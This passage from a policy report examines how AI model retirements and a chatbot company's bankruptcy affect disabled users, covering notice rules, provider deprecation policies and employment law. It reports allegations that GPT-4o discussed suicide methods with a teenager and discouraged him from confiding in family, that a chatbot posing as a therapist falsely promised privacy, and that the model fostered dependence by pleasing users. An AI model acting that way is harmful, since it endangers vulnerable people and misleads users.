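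When a bankrupt company sells its assets free of existing claims, the buyer can generally acquire its app and models without becoming liable for what the company told its customers, unless the buyer agrees to take on those commitments. Character.AI, which runs a service for chatting with AI characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a plan to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows.

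Even so, the sale will probably keep the service running. On 2 December, the company named the winning bidder, which had offered more than $32 million for the platform. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts of under-18s would not transfer. The court has yet to approve the deal. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month, which would be 11 weeks after the filing. A second bidder is in reserve if the first deal fails.

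Keeping the chat histories helps continuity but can harm privacy. A disabled customer who has told an assistant about their condition may want the new owner to keep that information, or may not want a stranger to have it. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, reports that a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised testers that anything they shared would remain private. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling user data, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the company's standard sale contract.

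Jones wants the court to pause the sale of the data and models until the court knows how the company built them. A long pause might protect users' privacy but leave them without the service if the company ran out of money before the sale. Letting each user choose whether to transfer, download or delete their history would avoid much of the conflict between privacy and continued service.

### Notice rules for medical devices

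The European Union requires manufacturers to give notice before they stop supplying some medical devices. Article 10a of the Medical Devices Regulation has imposed this duty since 10 January 2025, according to *Shortage of Medical Devices*, a page from Slovenia's regulator, JAZMP. The duty applies when a manufacturer expects an interruption or end of supply and can reasonably foresee that this could cause serious harm, or a risk of it, to patients or public health. Custom-made devices are exempt.

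The manufacturer must give at least six months' notice unless there are exceptional circumstances. The law firm Taylor Wessing finds the provisions vague enough to leave serious doubt about when they apply. Casus Consulting's *Regulation 2024/1860 Published* (2024) lists the national regulator, importers, distributors, health institutions and health professionals as recipients of the notice. Patients are not on the list, so they depend on someone else to pass on the news.

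Article 10a might not have helped Argus II users even if it had existed in 2020. It covers the supply of devices, but these users were harmed mainly by losing support for devices they already had. A company that runs out of money within weeks might also argue that its circumstances were exceptional.

The US rule, section 506J of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is narrower. It requires manufacturers of certain devices to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of a permanent end or an interruption in manufacturing that is likely to disrupt US supply significantly during a public health emergency or in the period before one, according to RegDesk, a consultancy. Manufacturers must give at least six months' notice or, if that is impossible, notice as soon as practicable. At other times, notice is voluntary, according to FDA's *Medical Device Supply Chain and Shortages*.

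Most AI tools fall outside both rules because they are not medical devices. The EU definition includes products that compensate for a disability, but only if the manufacturer intends them for that purpose. An app sold to blind people for reading medicine labels might conceivably qualify, but a general chatbot would not, even if many blind people used it for the same task.

Even an AI tool that qualified as a medical device might not trigger either rule. The EU rule applies only if the manufacturer foresees serious harm to patients or public health, and losing a job probably doesn't count. The US rule covers interruptions in manufacturing, and closing an online service doesn't interrupt manufacturing.

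A notice rule for AI tools could use the six-month period from Article 10a. But it would have to cover common assistive uses, even those the supplier didn't intend, and treat the loss of someone's ability to work as serious harm. It should also require suppliers to tell users directly. This is easier for an online service than for a wheelchair manufacturer, because it can show a message to everyone who signs in.

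### What each remedy preserves

The remedies differ in whether they save the tool itself, the means of rebuilding it, or only the user's time to prepare.

| Remedy | What the user keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to find and learn a replacement | There may be no replacement |
| Spare parts | The same device while stocks last | Some parts cannot be replaced |
| Money in escrow | Support or hosting for a fixed period | The money runs out |
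| Documents in escrow | A chance that someone else can repair it | Nobody may take on the work |
| Open release of code | A chance of a similar tool | Somebody must maintain and host it |
| Transfer to a successor | The tool, and perhaps the account and history | The new owner may change or close it |

Advance notice makes most of the other remedies more useful, because volunteers need time to turn released code into a working app and users need time to learn it. But notice alone does little for someone with an implant that no other company can support.

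An AI service has no exact equivalent of spare parts. The closest is keeping an old version running for a while, which may not cost much for a small app. Suppose 5,000 blind people each send an app 10 pictures a day, and the developer of the underlying model charges the app maker a fifth of a cent per picture. The bill would be $3,000 a month, so $18,000 in escrow would cover six months. The app would also need someone to fix faults and answer questions, which could easily cost more than the model.

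This money has to be outside the company's control, because creditors may take money in an ordinary company account when the company fails. Documents in escrow are useful for a similar reason. A repository can release them after the manufacturer has gone, whereas a right-to-repair law helps users only while the manufacturer is there to provide parts and software.

Releasing an app's code preserves less when the app depends on someone else's model. Volunteers could rebuild the screens and buttons but would still have to pay a model developer for the descriptions. If the developer had also retired the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the new app might behave differently from the old one. Users would be better protected if the app used a model anyone can download, provided someone could afford the computers to run it.

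A transfer to a successor preserves the most at first, because users keep the same tool and history. How long this lasts depends on why the new owner wanted the business. Character.AI's buyer is paying for the platform and says it will keep operating it. Nano Precision Medical's main business, by contrast, was unrelated to vision. Its chief executive said in 2022 that he was open to supporting Argus users as far as the new company could, a much weaker commitment than a term in the merger agreement.

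Microsoft could extend Soundscape's deadline by two months because it was not in financial trouble. A failing start-up usually can't do that, so start-ups need to set aside the money and documents while they are still doing well.

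## Retiring an AI model that disabled people rely on

A large AI developer usually retires a model while its business is doing well, so it can choose the date. Its customers keep their accounts and chat histories, and they can use a newer model that does better on most tests. But when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with 15 days' notice, some disabled users said no newer model could do what GPT-4o did for them.

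### Why developers retire models

Developers retire models mainly because computing capacity is limited. Before a model can answer anything, a developer has to load its weights, the numbers it learned in training, into the memory of specialised chips. A popular model uses its chips efficiently because they process many people's requests together, while a little-used model leaves them idle much of the time. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

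An old model can also cost more per request than a newer one. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's API charged $2.50 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o in late 2025. The newer and more capable GPT-5.1 cost $1.25 for input and the same for output.

Each extra model also needs upkeep, including customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. A long list of models can confuse customers too. In a 2026 email to API customers, reproduced in the forum post *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it was retiring a group of models to improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model.

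Finally, an old model may be unsafe. Of these reasons, only safety can require a developer to act within days. A developer with enough money can tolerate idle chips and a crowded menu for a few more months.

### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that users had no transition period. The older models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, and old GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. Businesses that used the API kept GPT-4o.

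Many users complained. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to its Plus plan and watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August, all paying users had it again. Altman then wrote, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had a better personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company said retiring it would let them concentrate on the models most people used.

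Other customers had longer, depending on how they reached the model.

| Way of using GPT-4o | Last day or shutdown date | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| "chatgpt-4o-latest" in the API | 16 February 2026 | About 3 months |
| Custom GPTs on business and education plans | 3 April 2026 | About 9 weeks |
| Dated versions in the API | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

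Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions. The April date comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the nine weeks are counted from 29 January, on the assumption that OpenAI told these customers that day. A worker whose employer had built a custom GPT therefore had the model for seven weeks longer than one who paid for a personal subscription.

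The group was larger than the 0.1% figure suggests. Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people. The number would be lower if OpenAI was counting only daily users, but it was probably still in the hundreds of thousands. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so if one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Nobody knows how many of these users were disabled people who relied on the model.

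Altman had promised plenty of notice before GPT-4o was retired, but the 15 days users got, which included only ten full working days, seems short by OpenAI's own standard. Its policy gives API customers at least six months' notice for its main models. OpenAI had warned users in August that GPT-4o might not last, which gave them six months to look for something else. But a warning without a date is hard to plan around, and someone told to expect plenty of notice could reasonably wait for it. Although Altman hadn't said how much notice he would give, he had made a definite commitment to give it, and under Scanlon's Principle F the subscribers who relied on that commitment were entitled to have him keep it.

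### What Duchesne and Xu found

Duchesne and Xu opened their survey to the #keep4o campaign on X and a Reddit complaints forum on 4 December 2025. Paying users still had GPT-4o then, but OpenAI was routing some of their requests to other models. Of the 659 respondents, 645 passed the checks for attention and experience with the models. Duchesne and Xu prepared the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware.

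Among surveyed GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition, 65% (236 of 362) called the model a significant or essential accessibility aid. Autistic users described most specifically how it helped. Of the 78 who answered, 87% said they could communicate naturally with it without having to "translate", and 54% said its predictable patterns reduced their mental load. The survey provides much less evidence about blind workers who use AI to read images. Most respondents used text, and only about six said they used voice because a visual or motor impairment made text difficult.

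About 90% of current users with conditions had looked for another model to meet their accessibility needs, and 94.5% of those who looked found none adequate. Routing also seemed to affect disabled users more. When asked about difficult moments, 55.1% of current users with conditions said they had lost necessary support because of routing, compared with 35.2% of those without conditions.

Respondents also rated their functioning and wellbeing from 1 to 10 for three periods. On average, current users with conditions reported a rise of 4.1 points when they started using GPT-4o and a fall of 4.1 points after 7 August, when their access became unstable.

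### Problems with the survey

The 65% figure can't be used to estimate how many disabled ChatGPT users depended on GPT-4o, because people who switched to GPT-5 and liked it had little reason to follow the campaign.

Another problem with the 94.5% figure is that it covers only current users, which leaves out anyone who had found a good replacement and left. Duchesne and Xu asked former users separately, and 34% of the 47 who had mainly used GPT-4o for accessibility gave a suitable alternative as one reason for leaving. Replacing the model was evidently hard for many of these people, but it was possible more often than the 94.5% figure suggests.

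Duchesne and Xu's involvement in the campaign may have affected their questions, although they disclosed it and published their questions and code. For example, autistic users who wanted to say that GPT-4o served as a "cognitive bridge" could answer only that it helped significantly or that they depended on it, not that it helped a little. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the results.

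The wellbeing ratings depend on respondents' memories, in December 2025 and during a dispute with OpenAI, of how they felt before they started using GPT-4o, in some cases more than a year earlier. The reported fall is also surprisingly large. On average, respondents said they had lost everything they had gained from GPT-4o, even though they still had it, with interruptions. Either routing was extremely harmful to them or their anger affected the ratings, and the survey cannot show how much each contributed.

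Duchesne and Xu compare GPT-4o's benefits with those of antidepressants. They found that differences in how much people relied on the model as an aid accounted for 8.4% of the variation in how much they said their lives had improved (*R²* = 0.084). Trials of antidepressants find that patients taking the drug do better than those taking a placebo by about 0.30 to 0.36 standard deviations, a measure called *d*. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is:

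*R² = d² / (d² + 4)*

This gives 0.02 to 0.03 for antidepressants, so the arithmetic is right, but the two numbers measure different things. The trials assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo, so other causes of improvement should affect both groups about equally. The survey has no comparison group and correlates two opinions that the same person gave at the same time. Someone who loves GPT-4o is likely to give high answers to both questions. Patients who believed strongly in their pills would probably show the same kind of correlation even if the pills were placebos.

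The survey is still useful for identifying functions, such as predictable phrasing and help with starting tasks, that a developer could test in a replacement. A company that had looked for disabled users who relied on the model before announcing its retirement could have gathered much better evidence than two volunteers did.

### Accommodation or unhealthy attachment

Serious safety concerns also counted against GPT-4o. In an August 2025 statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI admitted that the model "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". That month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions.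 OpenAI denied causing Raine's death and said ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

If even some of these allegations are true, the warmth that many users valued could be dangerous to a person in crisis. In November 2025, an OpenAI researcher who posts on X as Roon criticised GPT-4o more broadly as "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behaviour did not reliably serve people's real interests. According to VentureBeat, Roon saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they fought to keep it. This argument is weak because people would also campaign to keep a tool that simply worked, just as wheelchair users protest about slow repairs without being unhealthily attached to their wheelchairs.

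Duchesne and Xu argue that OpenAI's safety measures cannot distinguish harmful dependence from healthy use of an aid. They say a disabled person who describes a difficult day may therefore be routed to a more cautious model just when they need their usual one. In early February 2026, they emailed a follow-up survey to some of their disabled respondents and received 110 replies. Of these, 79% said the restrictions had made their accessibility use harder or impossible, and only 3% said the restrictions had led them to reach out to other people. The sample is too biased to give reliable rates, but OpenAI could measure the same outcomes across all its users.

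They also criticise two studies of emotional reliance by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for not measuring people's wellbeing before they started using AI. The studies therefore cannot show whether a lonely heavy user was even lonelier beforehand. This criticism is fair, but their own respondents recalled the earlier period months later, which is a weak substitute for measuring wellbeing at the time.

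The survey cannot separate functional dependence from emotional attachment. Everyone in it knew which model they were using, so a person who said that GPT-5 did not help might have been missing either a function or GPT-4o itself. A blind trial could separate the two better. Researchers could give 60 autistic users each model for two weeks without naming it, with the newer one set to a warm tone, and count the tasks they started and the difficult emails they sent. If they got less done with the newer model, they would have lost a function. Some would probably recognise GPT-4o's style, so the blinding would be imperfect.

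Even a good trial might not completely separate disability-related need from dependence. A person who is too anxious to open a letter from the tax office may need encouragement first, in which case the chatbot's warm tone is part of how it helps. The same person could also be using the chatbot to avoid friends. It seems better to ask which uses help and which do harm than to classify the person as disabled or dependent.

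In the follow-up survey, 94% of respondents said they would sign a waiver taking responsibility for their own use in exchange for an end to routing. A waiver would suit many adults, but someone developing a delusion is poorly able to judge the risk. OpenAI would still need a way to intervene when a conversation became dangerous.

Safety is a good reason to change or retire GPT-4o, but it doesn't explain why subscribers got only 15 days' notice. OpenAI had known about the problem since at least August and had kept the model available to paying users for six months. Its January announcement did not give safety as a reason, although a company facing lawsuits might have avoided the subject. OpenAI also left versions of GPT-4o in the API for another 11 months. Giving subscribers another month or two, with the existing safeguards in place, would have added some risk, but OpenAI had already accepted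 that risk for much longer.

### Current retirement policies

Four large suppliers publish rules or notices about retirement, mostly for customers of their APIs.

| Supplier | Notice | After the retirement date | Preservation of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for main models, 3 for specialised ones, about 2 weeks for previews | Normal access ends; dedicated capacity in some cases | No commitment in the policy |
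| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail, with one exception so far | For at least the company's lifetime |
| Google (Gemini API) | From none to 29 days in recent cases | Requests go to a newer model | No commitment in its notices |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days, with the date set at launch | Automatic upgrade for many customers; otherwise requests fail | No commitment in the policy |

OpenAI has the longest minimum notice period but does not seem to be following it for GPT-4o. On 14 October 2026, it told API customers that the remaining dated versions would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the announcement mentions no such reason. GPT-5 got exactly six months' notice. OpenAI's help pages on retired models in ChatGPT set no minimum for people with personal subscriptions.

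Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises less notice but also lists an earliest retirement date for most current models. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, will stay available for at least a year, so app makers know from the start roughly how long they can count on it. However, Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025.

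Google retires models the fastest. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026 and began redirecting all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash eight weeks later, on 8 October, with no earlier warning in its changelog. On 18 September, Google said that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would continue "until further notice". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, Google deprecated two of them on 2 November and redirected their requests on 1 December. Also on 1 December, it announced that Gemini 4 Argon, then seven weeks old, would follow on 15 December.

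Redirecting requests to another model keeps an app running, which helps if a small app maker has missed the notice. But a blind user's image descriptions may then come from a different model overnight, without any indication that it has changed. Under Anthropic's system, the app breaks, so everyone notices. It would be better for disabled users if providers redirected requests only after a notice period and tagged each answer with the model that produced it, so that the app could announce the change.

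Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models and others, has the most predictable timetable. It normally stops accepting new customers for a model 12 months after launch and schedules retirement at 18 months, with a replacement available for testing about 90 days before then. It does not grant extensions, but it can retire a model sooner because of a security or compliance problem.

Providers can also retire the same model on different dates. Microsoft scheduled its last standard version of GPT-4o to retire on 1 October 2026, more than three months before the model's retirement from OpenAI's own API. Google has separate rules for Google Cloud, its service for larger businesses, where it blocks new access to a model one month before retirement and then deactivates the model permanently. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer reported finding one Google page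 that listed no shutdown date for that model and another that gave 20 October 2026. A worker using an app built on a model has little chance of finding out when it will be retired if a professional developer cannot.

Anthropic is the only one of the four that has promised to preserve the weights of its released models. It also kept Claude Opus 3 available after formally retiring it on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying subscribers can still use the model and that others can request it through the API. Anthropic chose this model partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and did not promise to do the same for others.

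### Longer notice

Longer notice would help the most people for the least money. At launch, a developer could publish the minimum time each model will stay available, then later give subscribers as well as API customers at least six months' notice of the retirement date. This would be expensive only if the developer had to keep the model running longer to give that notice.

A developer can announce a model's retirement date before it names the replacement. With the date alone, a worker can start saving useful instructions, trying other products and asking an employer for help. Microsoft reasonably waits until 90 to 120 days before retirement to name the replacement, because newer models arrive so fast that an earlier choice might no longer be the best one.

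A long notice period is also risky when the model is unsafe, so the notice requirement needs an exception like the one for urgent fixes. A developer that uses the exception should have to state the danger, because otherwise it could describe any inconvenient model as a safety problem.

### An overlap period

During an overlap, people can use both the old and new models. Subscribers effectively had a six-month overlap with GPT-4o, but free users lost it in August 2025 and never got it back. An overlap for disabled users would have to include free accounts, perhaps with a daily limit, because many of the people who most need it cannot pay.

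The cost per person depends mainly on how many people share it. Suppose a developer keeps ten copies of an old model running, each on eight chips that cost $3 an hour. That costs about $175,000 a month, or $526,000 for three months. If 5,000 people depend on the model, the cost is $105 each. If their time is valued at $30 an hour, the overlap is worth its cost if it saves each person three and a half hours. These figures are invented, but a developer could do the same calculation with its real costs.

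When the old and new models are both available for a time, some people will ignore the overlap until the last week. Reminders inside the product would help, as would a button that sends the same request to both models.

### Migration help tested with disabled users

OpenAI advises API customers to run typical requests through both the old and new models and compare the results before switching. This is good advice for a company with engineers, but a blind worker may not be able to tell what the new model has left out.

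Testing could catch problems like a recent one with OpenAI's speech models. In the OpenAI forum thread *Gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-12-15 still truncates final sentences; 2025-03-20 is being deprecated*, developers complained that the newer version of a text-to-speech model cut off the ends of passages. One also said it ignored instructions the older version had followed. If an app used the newer version to read a letter aloud, a blind listener might miss the final sentence, which could contain the deadline for a reply. OpenAI had planned to shut down the older version in July 2026 but now lists both versions for retirement in January 2027, with a third model as the replacement.

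A developer could pay 60 disabled people $50 an hour to spend five hours each doing their usual tasks with the old and new models. This would cost $15,000, plus staff time. The developer should recruit widely, because members of a campaign to save the old model may be unusually hard to satisfy, and people who have never used it cannot say what is missing. It could then use the results to write a short guide to the settings and instructions that restore as much of the old behaviour as possible.

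OpenAI's settings for warmth and enthusiasm were a reasonable attempt to help users switch from GPT-4o. But in Duchesne and Xu's follow-up survey, everyone who had tried GPT-5.2 as a replacement said it did not meet their accessibility needs. They answered within days of learning that they would lose GPT-4o, so the result probably exaggerates the problem. If OpenAI had tested the settings before the announcement, it would have learned whether they worked for people who were not already angry.

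Testing cannot guarantee that a replacement will suit everyone. If testing reveals a serious loss that the developer cannot fix, the developer should say so and allow more time before retiring the old model.

### Paid access to old models

Some companies already sell longer access to older models, mainly to organisations. OpenAI's retirement policy mentions dedicated capacity for some API customers after a model is shut down. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains how an administrator can turn on older models for a workplace or university while they remain available. This does not help the many disabled workers whose employers provide no AI. Others benefit only if their employer has bought the right plan and the administrator agrees.

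Selling access to individuals may be affordable. Suppose a person sends GPT-4o 50 messages a day through the API, each with 2,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation, and gets 300-token replies. At the prices VentureBeat reported, this costs 40 cents a day, or $12 a month. But those prices are based on a busy model, and the developer needs a minimum number of chips even if only a few people stay. With the ten copies in the example above, about 8,800 subscribers paying $20 a month would cover only the computing.

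Charging disabled people extra to keep an aid they already had is also unfair, even if it is better than removing it. Duchesne and Xu acknowledge that some GPT-4o users could not afford to pay more. A public or charitable fund could pay for them, or the developer could include a year of legacy access in its ordinary subscriptions, as Anthropic in effect did with Claude Opus 3.

About 90% of the current GPT-4o users in the survey asked for a binding commitment to keep the model available permanently. That goes too far, because a company that released five models a year and kept them all would be running 50 after a decade, most of them for very few people, and would have to monitor each one for new kinds of misuse. It seems more reasonable to keep each model available for a fixed period, which the developer can renew if enough people still depend on it.

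### Releasing the weights

Two thirds of the current users also wanted OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, so that anyone with suitable computers could run it. This would protect them even if OpenAI changed its mind or went out of business, though most of them would still need someone to host the model.

In 2022, OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, a speech recognition model that can produce captions. OpenAI will remove its hosted version, whisper-1, from its API in February 2027, but because the weights are public, app makers can keep much the same captions by moving to another host or running Whisper on their own computers.

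Whisper turns speech into text, so it can do only limited harm. GPT-4o is much riskier to release. Anyone who had its weights could remove the safeguards, and OpenAI could not add new ones or take the model back. If the allegations in the lawsuits are right, vulnerable people could use it with no monitoring. A release could also reveal valuable techniques to competitors, though this matters less as the model gets older.

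Anthropic's promise to keep weights in storage avoids these risks and costs little, but it doesn't help users unless the company decides to run the model again. The promise also lasts only as long as Anthropic does. A developer could instead deposit the weights with a trustee that had permission to host the model, with safety monitoring, for people who depend on it if the developer stopped hosting it. The trustee would need money for chips and staff, and it would take over the hard decisions about which uses were too dangerous to allow.

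## How the duties divide among developers, app makers, employers and governments

No law requires a developer to hand an old model to a trustee or keep it running for the disabled people who use it. In the United States and Britain, the employer has the clearest legal duty to a disabled worker, but it does not control the model and may not know which one its software uses.

Suppose a blind analyst works for a consultancy with 400 employees, and clients often send charts as pictures. As an accommodation, the consultancy pays $20 a month for an app that describes the charts. An eight-person company makes the app, which runs on a large developer's model. The app maker has contracts with both the developer and the consultancy, but the analyst has a contract only with the consultancy.

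### What employers must do

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires private employers with at least 15 employees to provide a reasonable accommodation unless it would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act against private employers, describes this duty as ongoing in its guidance. If an accommodation does not work and the worker still cannot do an essential part of the job, the EEOC expects the employer to look for another accommodation. If there is none, the employer must try to move the worker to a vacant job they are qualified for. That job may be at a lower level, and the employer can usually pay the lower salary.

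The consultancy would therefore have to act if the app stopped describing charts properly, even if the developer was entirely to blame. But if nothing else worked, the analyst could end up in a worse-paid job without anyone having broken the law.

Undue hardship depends on the employer's resources, not on the worker's salary or on whether the benefits exceed the cost. Paying someone $30 an hour to read charts aloud for five hours a week would cost $7,800 a year, which a firm of 400 people could probably afford. Employers also have to consider outside help when they assess hardship. The Employer Handbook's *If Free Help Was Available and You Turned It Down* describes a $270,000 settlement with a company that allegedly rejected a state agency's free help with screen-reading software and then dismissed the blind employee who had asked for it.

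The UK's Equality Act 2010 requires employers of any size to make reasonable adjustments, including providing equipment and software, but it does not require technology that never fails. In *Mr A Campbell v North Lanarkshire Council* (2023), a blind council worker complained of problems with the JAWS screen reader on his laptop. The tribunal found the software usable and said the test was "one of reasonableness and not a counsel of perfection". The laptop had a second, built-in screen reader in case of a major fault, and he had a support worker for 21 hours a week. The tribunal added that an employer need not choose the best adjustment or the one the worker prefers.

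Employers face greater legal risk when a worker goes without a suitable tool for a long time. The Law Gazette reports that a tribunal found the UK government in breach for leaving a worker without voice recognition software for more than two years. In *Mr R Fray v Job Change 2007 West Midlands CIC*, an employer's failure to provide assistive software was the main reason the worker resigned. An adjustment can also be a fallback way of working. In *Ms L Tait v Holiday Extras Ltd* (2026), the employer should have let a worker switch to chat or email when she struggled with voice calls.

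### AI tools as accommodations

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether an employer must allow an AI tool as an accommodation. Maynard Nexsen's *Use of AI Tools as a Reasonable Accommodation?* (2026) identifies a case against Walt Disney World, filed in October 2025, as the first lawsuit on the question. A security worker wore Meta smart glasses, which her doctor had prescribed for an eye condition, until a manager noticed they were not ordinary glasses. She then asked for an accommodation, and Disney banned smart glasses for all employees. The case was still at an early stage in March 2026.

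*Therapist sues UPMC, alleges year of failed disability accommodations* (Romero, 2026) describes another lawsuit, brought by a therapist with ADHD and a severe memory impairment who asked his employer, the health system UPMC, for speech-to-text tools to help write clinical notes. He alleges that UPMC approved only one pilot tool, which its own IT staff thought unsuitable, and removed the technology altogether three months after his request. A benefits representative allegedly told him, "We cannot provide something to essentially do your job for you." No court had tested these claims when Romero reported them in August 2026.

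The representative's objection has some legal basis, because an accommodation should help a worker do the essential parts of a job, not remove them. If the app reads out the values in a bar chart, the analyst still has to work out what they mean. If it writes the whole analysis, the consultancy could fairly ask what it is paying the analyst for. Many tools can do both, which is a reason to agree on how the analyst may use the app rather than ban it. The objection is weaker if nondisabled colleagues use the same kind of software. The therapist's complaint, for example, says a UPMC newsletter praised AI note-taking as "game changing" for doctors.

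### When the software belongs to another company

An employer keeps its duty even when it buys the technology from someone else. In 2025, the EEOC sued the publisher Pearson Education because blind employees could not properly use benefits, leave and training platforms that Pearson got from vendors. Pearson agreed in August 2026 to pay $150,000, according to the EEOC. It must also notify its vendors that they need to improve their platforms, HR Dive reports. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC considers requiring vendors to supply accessible platforms a possible accommodation in itself.

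Rodriguez (2026), in *Pearson ADA settlement raises questions over vendor liability*, points out that every employer using outside technology for personnel matters is exposed in the same way. But a settlement does not set a precedent, and the EEOC complained that the platforms were inaccessible, not that a vendor had changed or withdrawn them.

The EEOC's guidance on rented offices may be a better analogy for a retired model. If an employer needs the landlord's permission to alter the building for a disabled worker, it must make a good-faith effort to get it. If the landlord refuses, the employer does not have to make that change but must provide another effective accommodation if it can. By analogy, the consultancy should ask the app maker for more time with the old model and, if the app maker refuses, find another app or a human reader. The EEOC also reminds employers to think about accommodations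 when they negotiate with landlords. Likewise, a careful employer buying software would ask for notice of retirements and major changes.

### Contracts and disclaimers

Suppliers of AI services commonly offer them "as is", reserve the right to change or end them, and limit damages to roughly what the customer paid in the past year. Under these terms, the consultancy could recover at most $240 from the app maker, even if it lost a client because the app misread a chart. The app maker would face similar limits if it claimed against the developer. English law sometimes lets a person enforce a contract that others made for their benefit, but commercial contracts often exclude this right, so the analyst would probably have no claim under either contract.

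Courts don't uphold every disclaimer. Under UK law, a business that limits its liability in standard terms generally has to show that the limit is reasonable. In the United States, a federal judge in California allowed customers to pursue some claims that Meta made its Portal display devices obsolete by removing major apps, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Dismiss Claims Against Meta For Making 'Portal' Products Obsolete* (2026). The judge dismissed their other claims, which they may revise, and they have not yet won anything.

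A supplier takes a greater legal risk when it makes specific promises. Three small businesses bought a tool from accessiBe, which had said the tool would make their websites meet accessibility guidelines within 48 hours and protect them from ADA lawsuits. All three were later sued under the ADA. *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week* concludes from a March 2026 ruling in their case against accessiBe that fine print does not excuse a company's own fraud. An app maker that told the consultancy its descriptions were always accurate would be in a weaker position than one that had described the app's limits honestly.

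The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It could help someone injured because an app misread a medicine label, but it does not cover purely financial losses such as a missed promotion.

### Accessibility law

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since 28 June 2025, covers whether disabled people can use a product but not how long the product will remain available. It applies to a fixed list of products and services, including smartphones, e-books, consumer banking and online shopping. Image-description apps are not on the list, though the page where customers buy a subscription probably counts as online shopping. If the developer shut down the model that such an app relies on, the app's buttons could all still meet the Act's requirements even though the app could no longer describe images.

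Accessibility standards also barely cover the quality of an AI tool's answers. *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, do not cover what a model produces. An app could therefore meet the guidelines with a text description that a screen reader handles perfectly but that gives the wrong figures.

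In a recent settlement, American Airlines agreed to build the guidelines into reservation software planned for 2027 and to pay $200,000 to a blind employee (EEOC, 2026). The airline allegedly kept her on unpaid leave for almost four years instead of enabling her to use a screen reader, and then fired her. It must have a specialist audit the new software at launch and spend up to 120 hours of labour fixing any remaining barriers. The announcement does not mention another audit after later updates, which could cause a regression.

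### Public funding and purchasing

Governments can pay for help that an employer cannot or will not buy. Britain's Access to Work scheme funds equipment and human support, including the council employee's support worker in the Campbell case. It could also pay for someone to read the analyst's charts.

Funding also does not ensure that the worker gets the equipment. Irwin Mitchell's *Auxiliary aids and reasonable adjustments* (2026) describes an inspector who returned to work at Ofsted, England's education inspectorate, after cancer surgery. The government agreed to pay for aids such as a special chair and a voice recorder, but Ofsted did not provide them and later dismissed her. A tribunal rejected her claim about the aids, but an appeal tribunal found the decision "extensively flawed" and sent all her claims back for a new hearing.

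Public bodies and employers can also be slow to decide on accommodations. *Labor looks to AI to tackle accommodation requests from disabled employees* (Heckman, 2026) reports that employees of the US Department of Labor have waited months or longer for decisions. An outage lasts hours, and a developer may give 60 days' notice before retiring a model. If the analyst has to apply for a human reader after the app fails, the decision may come too late. It would be better to approve the reader in advance, for use whenever the app is unavailable.

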